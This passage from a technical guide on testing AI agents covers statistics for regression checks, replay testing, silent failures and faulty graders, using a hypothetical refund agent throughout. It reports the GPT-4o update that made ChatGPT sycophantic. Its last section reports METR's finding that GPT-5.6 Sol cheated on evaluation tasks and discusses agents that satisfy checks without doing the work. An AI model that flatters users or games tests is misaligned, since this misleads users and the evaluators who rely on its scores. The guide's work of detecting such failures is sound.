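| 77% | 2,900 |
| 79% | 25,600 |

Most teams do far fewer runs. With 100 runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is √(0.337/100), or about 6 points. If the shop observes 80% before the change and 77% after, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 14 points to a rise of 8. This result is inconclusive, and a test of this size would detect a real 3-point fall less than 10% of the time.

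Running the same tasks through both versions can considerably reduce the number of tasks needed. Suppose 10% of outcomes change, with 6.5% of tasks newly failing and 3.5% newly passing. The other 90% have the same result in both versions and add no noise to the comparison. The formula becomes 7.84 × 0.10/0.03², which gives about 870 tasks. Roughly 57 would newly fail and 30 would newly pass.

This reduction in the number of tasks depends on how consistent the agent is. Agent A always passes or always fails a given task, so its outcomes change only when the agent changes. Agent B has an 80% chance of passing each task, so two runs of the same version would differ on 32% of the tasks. If a change lowered its success rate to 77%, the old and new versions would differ on about 34% of the tasks, and the shop would again need about 2,900 tasks.

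*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason et al., 2026) analyzed 60,000 attempts at problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. Even at temperature zero, the total score had a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points between identical runs. The difference between two single runs therefore has a standard deviation of at least 2.1 points, so an apparent change of 2 or 3 points may be noise. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point fall on these 500 problems, a team would have to run the whole set about four times with each version.

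One task can also account for an apparent change. In an example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), one configuration led another by 0.054 on a group of tasks and by 0.300 on a single task. In a group of five tasks, that one task would add 0.06 to the average lead, which is more than the total. The engineer should therefore also compare the results for each task separately. If the old version passed the kettle task in all 20 runs and the new one fails once in five runs, a result like this would occur by chance 20% of the time if the versions were equally good. With two failures in five, the probability would be about 3%. When comparing many tasks, the engineer should still confirm such a result on new runs before rejecting the change.

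Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a 10-point fall takes about 100 runs per scenario, and that at $5 to $15 a run, each check of a 50-scenario suite would cost $25,000 to $75,000. His own runs were far cheaper, at $227 for 7,605 test runs, or about 3 cents each. His estimate of 100 runs is low for comparing two versions. With the 90% power he assumes, detecting a fall from 90% to 80% would take about 260 runs of each version.

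Sequential testing, in which the tester stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough either way, reduced the number of runs by 78% in Bhardwaj's experiments. The shop has to fix the stopping rule in advance, because stopping whenever the result looks good makes it easier for a bad change to pass. Bhardwaj also reduces each trace to a "fingerprint", a short list of numbers that describes features such as the tools used and the structure of the output. Comparing fingerprints detected changes 86% of the time where pass-or-fail results detected none. However, a new fingerprint doesn't necessarily mean the agent got worse, since an agent that starts to read the policy before the order may still issue the same refunds. Bhardwaj was testing his own tool, so an independent trial would be useful.

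### Two Claude Code changes in 2026

Two of the three harness changes behind the Claude Code complaints of early 2026 passed through regression testing. They reached users for different reasons.

In February 2026, Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code with the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, set to high. For some users, the model occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. On March 4, Anthropic changed the default to medium, which made waits much shorter but slightly reduced quality, according to *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. When users complained, Anthropic added a startup notice and a visible effort selector so they could switch back, but most stayed on the default. Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.

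Anthropic's internal tests had detected this decline. The company judged it small enough to accept in exchange for speed, but many users disagreed. A regression check needs an agreed limit on how much quality the team will give up. Basing that limit on the average over most tasks may be a mistake, because a programmer with a hard problem may care little about faster answers to easy ones.

The other change was a line in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the harness gives the model. Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, which helps it on hard problems but uses more tokens. Before releasing the model, Anthropic added a line telling it to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100, unless a task required more detail. The company tested the prompt for several weeks, found no regressions in the evaluations it ran, and released it with Opus 4.7 on April 16.

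While investigating the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure each line's effect, a method known as ablation. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limit on April 20. The published account doesn't give the number of tasks or runs, and one of many evaluations may show a drop by chance, though this is less likely when two models show the same drop.

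Even 2,900 runs of the original suite would have shown no change if the length limit harmed only kinds of work that the suite didn't include. Anthropic now runs a broad suite on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and continues to test the effect of single lines. It also plans a waiting period and a gradual release for any change that might reduce intelligence. The company found that the limit caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, so the shop should test the complete version it intends to release, not just single lines.

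### A suite that lacked the property that broke

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is a clearer case of a missing test. The update made the model in ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning it pleased users at the expense of honesty or good advice. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the tests the company ran before release.

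OpenAI tested the update on prepared questions in areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but none of the release evaluations measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the favorable numbers and released the update on April 24 and 25. By Sunday, April 27, it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

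The fault may even have improved the A/B test results. The test relied on signals such as thumbs-up ratings and users' preferences between two responses, and OpenAI acknowledges that such feedback can favor more agreeable answers. The update's training had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward, so the training and the test shared a bias. A larger trial would have measured users' approval more precisely, but it would not have shown whether the answers were good for them.

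As with the length limit, a combination of changes may have caused the problem, according to OpenAI's early assessment. Each change had seemed beneficial on its own. The company added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would block future releases over behavior problems even when A/B results looked good.

The shop could make the same mistake with a suite that tests only refund amounts. Suppose a new model issues the correct $40 refund but also promises a free replacement, which the shop doesn't offer. The suite passes because every amount is correct. If such promises were common, a person who read 20 of the new version's conversations would have a good chance of noticing them. From then on, the suite needs a test for false promises.

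### Running only part of the suite

Broad test suites are slow to run. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studies an analytics agent at Meta with tens of thousands of users a month. One of the agent's main test suites has 519 questions and takes about three hours to run, and the team ran it 574 times in 52 days. The paper uses the first half of those runs to design shorter tests and the second half to measure how closely scores on the shorter tests matched the full suite's score.

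| Method | Average error with 100 questions | Average error with 200 questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random selection | 2.9 points | 1.8 points |
| Fixed selection, spread over all levels of difficulty | 2.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Adaptive selection | 2.0 points | 1.0 points |

The adaptive method in the table chooses each question based on the agent's answers so far. It then uses a statistical model, fitted to earlier runs, to predict the results of the questions it skipped. Although the adaptive method was the most accurate, the team adopted the fixed selection because it was simpler to operate.

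She and Lin also tried reusing old results. If a question had nearly always passed or nearly always failed during the previous seven days, they assumed the same result and ran only the other questions. This was less accurate than choosing questions at random. With 69% of the questions run, the error was 1.5 points, compared with 0.9 for a random selection of similar size. Reusing old results is also a poor basis for a regression check, because it assumes that the system still performs as it did the week before.

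The study measured errors in the total score and in the ranking of versions, but did not test whether a short suite detects regressions. An average error of 1 to 3 points is large compared with a 3-point fall, although some of it cancels out if both versions answer the same questions. A short suite may also omit the only gift-card task. After each change, the shop could run a sample of its routine requests and all the tests for past failures.

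*CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) uses a short test to find the groups of tasks that a change has harmed. It first runs the whole suite on the old version and computes ten measures from each trace, such as the share of steps that the agent spent testing its work. A search algorithm then divides the tasks into slices of 5 to 19 tasks with similar measures and mostly the same result. After a change, the software runs one to four tasks from each slice on the new version. A classifier trained on other changes predicts which slices got worse, and engineers examine the most suspicious slices first.

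Muse and colleagues tested this on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified with a simple coding agent and four changes.

| Change | Problems solved before | Problems solved after | Slices that got worse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Opus | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| New rules for submitting work | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
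| New format for tool calls | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

The total score rose after three of the four changes, but each time some slices got worse. This supports comparing results by type of task, though the count of worse slices is probably too high. A slice counted as worse if its failure rate rose at all, so one unlucky run was enough. The algorithm had also chosen slices whose tasks all had nearly the same result on the old version, and a slice in which every task passed can only stay the same or get worse. Some of these slices would probably have looked worse even if the old version had been rerun unchanged.

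CASPER found the harmed slices sooner than a random order did. Muse and colleagues plotted the share of harmed slices found against the share examined and measured the area under the curve. The area was 0.47 to 0.61 for CASPER and 0.40 to 0.45 for random order, an improvement of 7.7% to 49.5%. The improvement was 7.7% to 34.0% with one task per slice and 36.6% to 46.2% with four, but taking four tasks from each of 52 slices uses 208 of the 500 problems. The reported scores are also somewhat too favorable, because for each change they come from the variant of the method that did best on the same data.

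The shop would have to adapt the method, because one of CASPER's measures compares the files the agent edited with those in a known correct fix, and a refund has no equivalent. The shop could measure policy lookups and retries instead. A small shop can also sort its tasks by hand into gift cards, damaged goods and late deliveries, without a classifier.

### Replaying a recorded failure

A fresh run may not repeat the failure that developers want to fix. Suppose an agent once called the refund tool with the order number as the amount, and the tool paid $4,471. The developers add a limit to the tool and rerun the request. This time the model passes the correct amount, $40, so the rerun doesn't test whether the limit works.

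*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) lets developers test a change by replaying part of a recorded run. Developers mark each point where the agent calls the model, calls a tool or chooses a route, and the software saves the input and output each time a run reaches one. In a full replay, every marked point returns its saved output, so the run repeats exactly without calling the model. In a cut-point replay, developers choose which points run live with new code, and the rest return their saved outputs.

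For the $4,471 refund, the replay runs the new refund tool live on the model's old request, taken from the record. The test passes if the tool rejects the request, and it fails with the old tool. The tool should run in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, because otherwise testing the old version will pay the refund again.

Chawla and Koul tested Chronicle on six recorded incidents, each with a model call, a tool call and another model call. One was a refund based on an order number. In another, the agent sold about $190,000 of shares after a request for about $1,000. The cut-point tests failed all six faulty versions and passed all six fixes, as well as 30 harmless changes of wording. For comparison, the researchers also ran tests that took every output from the record. These failed both the faulty and the fixed versions, because they never ran the tool's code and always returned the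 old unsafe result.

The researchers then made 192 small changes to the code of the fixed tools, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to", to see whether the tests would detect them. The cut-point tests detected 51, and the tests that took everything from the record detected none. Of the 141 undetected changes, 110 had no effect on the recorded request, so no test based on that recording could have caught them. The other 31 altered details that the tests were designed to ignore, such as a status label, and none let the recorded unsafe action through. A recording of a $4,471 refund can't show whether the limit works at $501, so the shop should add cases just above and below the limit.

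Replaying all six incidents once took less than 4 milliseconds and made no calls to a paid model. Recording added 23 microseconds per marked point. The evidence is thin, because Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, fixes and tests together and used simulated models. The incidents also had no loops or retries, which are common in real agents.

*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, BMW and Amazon Web Services, 2026) describes a related method that replaces the model with prepared replies and tests whether the trace contains the expected tool calls. This makes tests of the surrounding code fast and repeatable. Like recordings, prepared replies don't show how a new model would respond.

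A replayed tool response also can't reveal that the live tool has changed. Suppose the order service used to give the kettle's price as 40, in dollars, and now gives 4000, in cents. The recording still contains 40, so the replay passes every night while the live agent proposes refunds of $4,000. Chronicle stops with an error if the new code reaches a recorded point more or fewer times than before, but that check misses this change because the number of calls is the same. The table compares what each kind of test can reveal.

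| Fault in | Every output from the record | Model's replies from the record, tool live | Complete new run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code between the marked points | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The shop's refund tool | No | Yes | Yes |
| The model or its prompt | No | No | Yes |
| An outside service | No | Only if the tool calls it live | Only if the test calls it live |

Each "yes" means only that the test can reveal some faults of that kind. Hidden inputs also weaken these tests. If the refund tool reads today's date from the computer's clock, the recorded request alone doesn't determine the result, and a live replay may behave differently next month. Developers have to mark the clock as a separate point or use a fixed date.

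The shop can pair replay with a small daily test of the real services. It could look up a permanent test order through the live order tool and compare the response with the recorded one. It would then catch a price of 4000 instead of 40 by the next morning. For payments, it could use the payment company's test environment, although the company may not update this on the same day as the live service.

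### How a suite goes out of date

Freezing the tasks makes results comparable, but the expected answers can go out of date. If the lawyers shorten the refund period from 30 days to 14, the expected answer for a stored request made 20 days after delivery becomes wrong, and an agent that follows the new policy fails the test. This can happen even if the policy stays the same. The kettle arrived 12 days before the customer's request. Unless the test also fixes the current date, the order will pass the 30-day limit less than three weeks later, and a correct agent will refuse the refund. When the shop corrects an expected answer, it should also rerun the old version of the agent, so that it compares both versions on the same test.

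The mix of requests also shifts. If gift cards made up 1% of refunds when the shop built its suite and now make up 20%, a score based on the old mix gives them too little weight.

Developers can also overfit a suite, which means improving its score without improving the agent. Suppose they test ten prompts, each with a true success rate of 80%, on 100 runs each and keep the one with the best result. That prompt will score about 86% on average through luck alone. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives a similar warning about choosing the best run after inspecting the results. Developers may also add a sentence to the prompt for every failed task until all of them pass. The shop can guard against both by keeping some tasks that the developers never see and by testing the chosen prompt on new requests.

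A suite can't test for a failure that nobody has foreseen or experienced. Any suite that used only new sessions, for example, would have missed the caching bug in Claude Code. Adding a test after every incident makes the suite better at catching old faults, but new faults may have nothing in common with the old ones. The shop should therefore give a new version to a small share of its customers first, read some of their conversations, and keep the old version ready.

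## Silent failures and tests of the checks themselves

If every test passes, the refund agent may be working, it may have a fault that nobody tested for, or the tests may have stopped working. The shop can't tell from the results which of these is true.

### What makes a failure silent

In a silent failure, the system does something wrong while every automatic indicator stays normal. The table compares this with three other ways the refund agent can fail.

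| Failure | Example | Automatic indicators | Customer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crash | The harness stops in the middle of a refund | Show an error | Gets no answer |
| Visible wrong answer | The reply offers $4,000 for a $40 kettle | May stay normal | Sees the mistake at once |
| Missed alarm | Tool errors pass their limit at night, and nobody reads the alert | Show the problem | May notice before the shop does |
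| Silent failure | The agent applies last year's policy and politely refuses | Stay normal | Gets a plausible answer |

A visible wrong answer can begin as a silent failure, but it is no longer silent once someone reads it. If a check raises an alarm and people miss it, the shop has to change who receives the alert, because the check itself worked.

Whether a failure is silent depends on which checks are running. The $65 refund is silent if the shop checks only the refund limit, but not if it also checks item prices.

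Operators of large cloud services faced silent failures before AI agents existed. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017), in *Gray Failure*, argue that subtle faults tend to cause the major breakdowns in cloud systems, because spare machines can replace a failed component only if something detects the failure. In a gray failure, a component gets worse without stopping, and failure detectors may miss the problem even though it affects users. *Paper review. Gray Failure* (2019) lists examples such as randomly lost network packets and leaking memory. The Paper Trail's *Gray Failures* (2020) gives an example in which test requests sent from inside a data center all succeed, while customers outside have spent an hour trying to get through an overloaded firewall. An online shop can reduce this gap by sending test requests through the web page its customers use.

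### One assistant, 22 incidents

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes silent failures in a personal assistant that Wu built and runs. The assistant has run on a single Mac since March 2026. It answers WhatsApp and Discord messages, and about 40 scheduled jobs summarize notes, papers and news. It had 4,286 unit tests and 827 other checks, such as whether every registered job was on the schedule. Twenty-two incidents between April 9 and June 2 got past these tests and checks, stayed silent for a time, and received a full written investigation.

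| Cause | Incidents | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The environment behaves unexpectedly | 1 | The messaging app folds long messages at an undocumented length |
| The code relies on a false assumption | 4 | A program looks for a file in three wrong places and runs without it for five days |
| An error gets lost or loses its cause | 5 | An alert says "Bad Gateway" but not that a free quota has run out |
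| A model turns an error into a false story | 4 | A digest reports a crisis that never happened |
| Someone skips a step, or a diagnostic tool is blocked | 8 | A finished job never runs because nobody put it on the schedule |

The failures stayed silent for between 13 hours and 60 days. In the 13-hour case, the agent saved some notes in a file that the software reserved for control instructions. The model then answered every message with a code word, which the software removed before sending, so the user received nothing. In the 60-day case, a backup to an external drive was failing because the operating system had denied access to the drive. The operating system also blocked the tools Wu used to investigate, so they returned empty results, which were recorded as normal.

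A person reading the assistant's output found about 70% of the failures, often from a vague impression such as "this digest looks shallow". Finding a silent failure typically took 10 to 100 times as long as repairing it. Wu now sets aside 30 minutes a week to read the output as a user would, without doing any programming. A language model also reviews the previous day's output. This reviewer has found real faults, but it had two bugs, one of which made it report a complete message as cut off.

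Wu also reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether the checks in place at the time could have caught them. Those checks could not have prevented any of the incidents, though they might have given a partial warning of two. In 12 cases, the fault involved something that no check covered. The checks added afterwards would block a repeat of 13 of the 15.

### The platform crisis

The false story in the table began with one malformed character. Every night, the assistant searches about 290 notes for common themes. It first calls a model to extract the main points, then makes another call to look for connections between them.

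1. The malformed character came from a web page. It interrupted the program while it was writing a request, so the server received an incomplete request and returned an error.
2. The logging code wrote the error message to the program's normal output instead of the separate channel for errors.
3. The next program treated everything in the normal output as extracted points and stored the error message with them.
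4. The model that looked for connections found error messages where it expected notes. It wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", about the company whose site hosts AI models.
5. The assistant sent this to the user as part of a routine digest.

No test failed and no alarm went off. Wu calls this kind of failure "fail-plausible" because the system turns an internal error into a believable statement. An ordinary gray failure gives the detectors no signal, and a fail-plausible one also falsely assures the user that the job worked.

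The most important repair was a short redirection that sends log messages to the error channel. The same kind of failure could happen in the shop if the policy search stored the page "Service temporarily unavailable" as the refund policy. The agent might then tell customers that the shop has suspended refunds. A simple format check on the stored page would prevent this.

### How far the figures reach

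The audit result of 0 out of 15 is almost no evidence of how good the earlier checks were. The study included an incident only if it affected the live system while the indicators stayed normal, so it excluded any fault that the checks had stopped. Checks that stopped 99 faults in 100 would still score zero on the one that got through. Wu makes this point about the unit tests, but it applies to the audit too. The same selection raises the share of failures found by people, because it left few other ways to find them.

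The 87% is a judgment about what the new checks would do, and it appears to include incidents that they would only partly block. Wu and Claude made these judgments and classified the incidents without independent reviewers. Claude also helped build the system and write the investigations, and it drafted the paper. The records are public, so others can check them.

The study covers one system with an unusually attentive owner, and the percentages may be quite different elsewhere. Some failures may still have been silent when the study ended, so the longest silence may have exceeded 60 days. Wu also included a few borderline cases, such as the "Bad Gateway" alert, which reached a person but gave no useful information. The study's strongest evidence is its detailed account of each incident, which shows that a system can pass thousands of tests and still have serious faults.

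Paul and Nandy report that, in their fault-injection experiments, checks on output quality caught 73% of silent declines before they affected users. This is consistent with Wu's figure of zero, because Paul and Nandy chose which faults to test, while Wu collected only faults that had escaped detection.

### Code that passes its tests

Failures can also stay silent when a test suite omits a requirement. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave 150 Python tasks to seven coding-agent frameworks, all using GPT-4o-mini. Some tasks were to write a secure version of insecure code, and others were to repair a known weakness in a real project. The runs produced 1,030 usable traces.

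The researchers first checked that the code was valid and passed the available functional tests. They then applied two security checks: a program that looks for dangerous patterns and a score for how exposed a weakness is. These checks flagged 252 pieces of code that had passed the earlier tests. Manual review confirmed 170 as silent failures, 39 of which had a partial defense.

The agent left out a necessary protection in 82 of the 170 cases, introduced a new weakness in 52, and provided inadequate protection in 36. In one example, it limited the input length and renamed some variables but left the dangerous call in place. The tests passed because they used only harmless inputs.

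Several frameworks included a reviewer agent, but in the confirmed cases it rarely flagged the security problem. On 26 tasks, at least three frameworks left the same type of weakness in the code, and these tasks account for 107 of the 170 failures. The frameworks used the same model and similar instructions, so their agreement was poor evidence that the code was safe.

Dividing 170 by 1,030 gives 16.5%, but this is not a general failure rate, because Bai and colleagues chose later tasks to find more examples of particular failures and used one older model. They reviewed by hand only the code that the security checks had flagged, so they would have missed any weakness that neither check caught. About a third of the flags were false alarms.

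A suite that tests only refund amounts would likewise pass an agent that never confirms the customer's identity.

### Breaking the system on purpose

A check may never fail because the system is healthy or because the check tests nothing. In Wu's assistant, the program that ran the checks looked for each check's code in a field with a particular name, but 67 checks had their code in a field with a different name. For those checks, the program ran empty code, which cannot fail, and recorded a pass. This went on for months, until Wu deliberately broke a rule to test a new check and the check still passed.

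Wu now tests every new check by introducing the fault it should detect, seeing whether the check goes off, and then undoing the fault. These tests also exposed checks that searched the code for a required phrase and found it in their own text. Another bug made the summary of results count checks that failed but ignore those that crashed, so it reported that all the rules held when some checks hadn't finished.

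The shop can test its own checks on a copy of the system that cannot send real money.

| Check | Fault to introduce | Expected response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refund limit | A proposed refund of $66 on the $65 order | The harness blocks the payment |
| Policy date | A policy page that expired yesterday | The harness rejects the page |
| Loop alarm | An order tool that always replies "try again" | An alert after the third identical call |
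| Memory comparison | A stored address that differs from the customer's message | A report of the mismatch |
| Final state | A refund tool that reports success without paying | A report that the refund is missing |

The tester first runs each check on the healthy copy, where it should raise no alarm. After introducing the fault, the tester uses the trace to confirm that the fault reached the agent, because retries can remove a fault before it has any effect. This probably happened to most of the faults injected in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. The tester then removes the fault and confirms that the alarm stops.

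The test should continue until an engineer receives the alert. During one outage of Wu's assistant, three alarms failed. A quiet-hours filter blocked the emergency messages, another program logged a warning without sending it to anyone, and a restart script reported success without checking that the system was running. An alert also needs a route that doesn't depend on the part that has failed. If the refund agent's server sends the alerts, nobody will be told when that server is down.

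If the shop introduces 20 faults and its checks catch 17, the detection rate is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 62% to 97%. This rate applies only to the kinds of fault the shop introduced, which are often more obvious than real ones. In a similar trial, Wu's checks caught all 16 faults, but only after Wu added checks for the ones missed at first. Ten of the 16 were also repeats of known incidents.

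### An agent that does nothing

An agent that takes no action should fail nearly every test. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that an agent returning empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, more than the 35% solved by an agent based on GPT-4o. In the tasks the empty agent passed, the customer asks for something impossible, such as a ticket change that the rules don't allow. A correct agent refuses and leaves the database unchanged. The empty agent passes because it also leaves the database unchanged. Such tasks make up 6% of τ-bench's retail tasks.

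The expected final state in these tasks is correct, but an agent that rightly refuses and an agent that does nothing both produce it. The shop has the same problem when a customer asks for a refund 40 days after delivery. If the test requires only that no refund appears in the database, an agent that crashes on startup will pass. The test should also require that the agent looked up the order and the policy and gave the customer the right reason.

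Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, tested the graders for 146 airline and banking tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. They gave each grader the known correct solution, an empty run, correct solutions in a different form, and near-misses that left out one required step or got one value slightly wrong. The graders judged every version correctly on 89 tasks. On another 33, they rejected the empty run but accepted at least one near-miss, catching only 53% of near-misses on average. On the remaining 24, the empty run passed the database comparison, and on 23 of those it received full marks.

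A grader can therefore reject an idle agent and still miss about half of the small errors. For the $40 kettle, useful near-misses for testing the grader include a refund of $41, a refund of $40 on the wrong order, and a correct refund without the customer's agreement. The shop should also try correct runs with different wording or a different order of lookups, to check that the grader isn't too strict.

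The known correct solution must also pass. When Zhang and colleagues ran the official solutions to 66 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, 22 failed their own tests and another 10 produced no verdict. The researchers' setup may have caused some of these failures, but an agent working in it would have failed too. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) examines 125 submitted tasks that no agent had legitimately passed. The pass rate is zero whether a task is beyond current agents or has unclear instructions or a broken solution.

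### Errors in the answer key

Some graders work as designed but compare the agent's answer with an incorrect reference answer. In a τ²-bench task described in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a customer cancels two flight reservations and asks for the total cost of the other upcoming flights. The agent correctly answers $708, the sum of $402 and $306. The grader's reference answer is $1,628, which wrongly includes cancelled reservations, so the agent fails.

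Such errors can affect a large part of a benchmark. Cuadron and colleagues found in 2025 that 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench had wrong answers, ambiguous instructions or similar faults. A perfect agent that was marked wrong on all 24 would score only 52%. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser and colleagues compared results on all 50 tasks with results on the 26 sound ones. Without the faulty tasks, accuracy rose significantly, and scores for predictability and safety improved for almost every agent.

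Calibration improved most, while consistency and robustness did not reliably improve. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that solves a task and says it is sure will look overconfident. A wrong key may also mark the same correct answer wrong every time, which makes the agent look perfectly consistent, so repeated runs won't reveal the error.

An ambiguous task can lower a pass^5 score more than average accuracy, because one failure in five runs is enough to fail the task. By reading traces, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues found in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) that errors and ambiguities in the airline tasks had caused the pass^5 of leading agents to be understated by nearly 50%. Judging by pass-or-fail results alone, the agents would have seemed unreliable.

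Zhu and colleagues assessed ten popular agent benchmarks and found flawed tasks in seven and flawed grading in seven. Graders can also go out of date. In OSWorld's Chrome browser section, 13 of 46 problems no longer worked because websites had changed, which lowered one agent's score by 28 percentage points. *HealthAgentBench* (2026) checks for such problems before adding a task by running several leading agents on it and reading what they did. The shop can do the same with any test that a good agent unexpectedly fails.

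### Measuring an LLM judge

If a language model judges the refund agent's runs, the shop needs to know how often the judge is wrong. A person can find out by grading a random sample of runs, including some that the judge passed and some that it failed, without seeing its verdicts.

Suppose the judge passes 900 of 1,000 runs. A person grades 100 of the passed runs and finds four wrong refunds, then grades 50 of the 100 failed runs and finds ten correct ones. Applying these rates to all the runs gives the following estimates.

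| | Correct refund | Wrong refund | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge passes | 864 | 36 | 900 |
| Judge fails | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 884 | 116 | 1,000 |

The judge is right 94.4% of the time, which sounds good, but it misses 36 of the 116 wrong refunds, or 31%. Its false alarm rate is 20/884, or 2.3%. A judge that passed everything would still be right 88.4% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

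κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of runs on which the judge and the person agree, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each passes a run. In this example, pₑ is 0.900 × 0.884 + 0.100 × 0.116, or 0.807, so kappa is 0.71. Kappa would be 0 for the judge that passes everything and 1 for a perfect judge.

These estimates are rough because the sample is small. Four errors in 100 are consistent with a true rate of 1.1% to 9.9%, so the judge may have passed between 10 and 89 wrong refunds. Human graders make mistakes too. When two researchers in the study by Bai and colleagues independently reviewed 35 cases, they agreed on 28.

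Some tests of a judge need no human grading. Zhang and colleagues tested the judge used in MCP-Atlas, a benchmark with 500 tasks, on answers whose correct grade they already knew. The judge fully accepted a word-for-word copy of the official answer on only 475 tasks, and it rejected a correct paraphrase on 47. When it graded the same input twice at temperature zero, its verdict changed on 72. Its instructions allowed numbers to be off by up to 5%, yet it rejected answers that were 4% off on 100 tasks and accepted answers that were 6% off on 40. Ordinary code would be more reliable for checking whether numbers are within the allowed range.

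Kirgis and colleagues recommend saving the judge's input, grading instructions and decision with each trace. If the judge's model changes and the pass rate jumps, the shop can grade the old runs again to see whether the agent or the judge caused the jump.

### When the system acts on the check

The tests described so far assume that the system doesn't respond to being tested. But an agent may find a way to satisfy a check without doing the work. The check then reports a success, and repeated runs won't expose the failure.

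In June 2026, cheating by a model made a widely followed measurement almost unusable. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR defines cheating as raising a score by exploiting faults in the test environment or breaking the task's rules. It detected a higher rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness.

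| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. Leaving out the runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which explains much of the very wide interval in the second row. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite are 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It believes the model is not far ahead of its competitors, based on other test results and the long-term trend.

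Even the usual method depends on detecting the cheating, since any cheating attempt that METR missed would count as a success. METR also notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the published account under a confidentiality agreement, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

If evaluators detect cheating less often in a later model, the model might be following the rules, or it might have become better at avoiding detection. METR finds it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's behavior was easy to see, and says it could become more concerned if future models showed much less of that behavior.

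A test can be unsound even if agents behaved well in past runs. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) found 24 tasks in the AutoLab benchmark that an agent could pass without the intended skill. Several agents did the work properly anyway, but the paper argues that the weakness still has to be fixed because the next agent may behave differently.

Developers can overfit to alarms as well as to test suites, even when the agent doesn't cheat. If they keep the prompt that sets off the fewest alarms, they may select one whose errors the alarms don't detect. To guard against this, a person should regularly read some runs that passed every check. Developers should also keep the graders and expected answers where the agent can't read or change them. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* recommends re-auditing these protections after any change to the tasks, the grader, the harness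 or the scoring rule.
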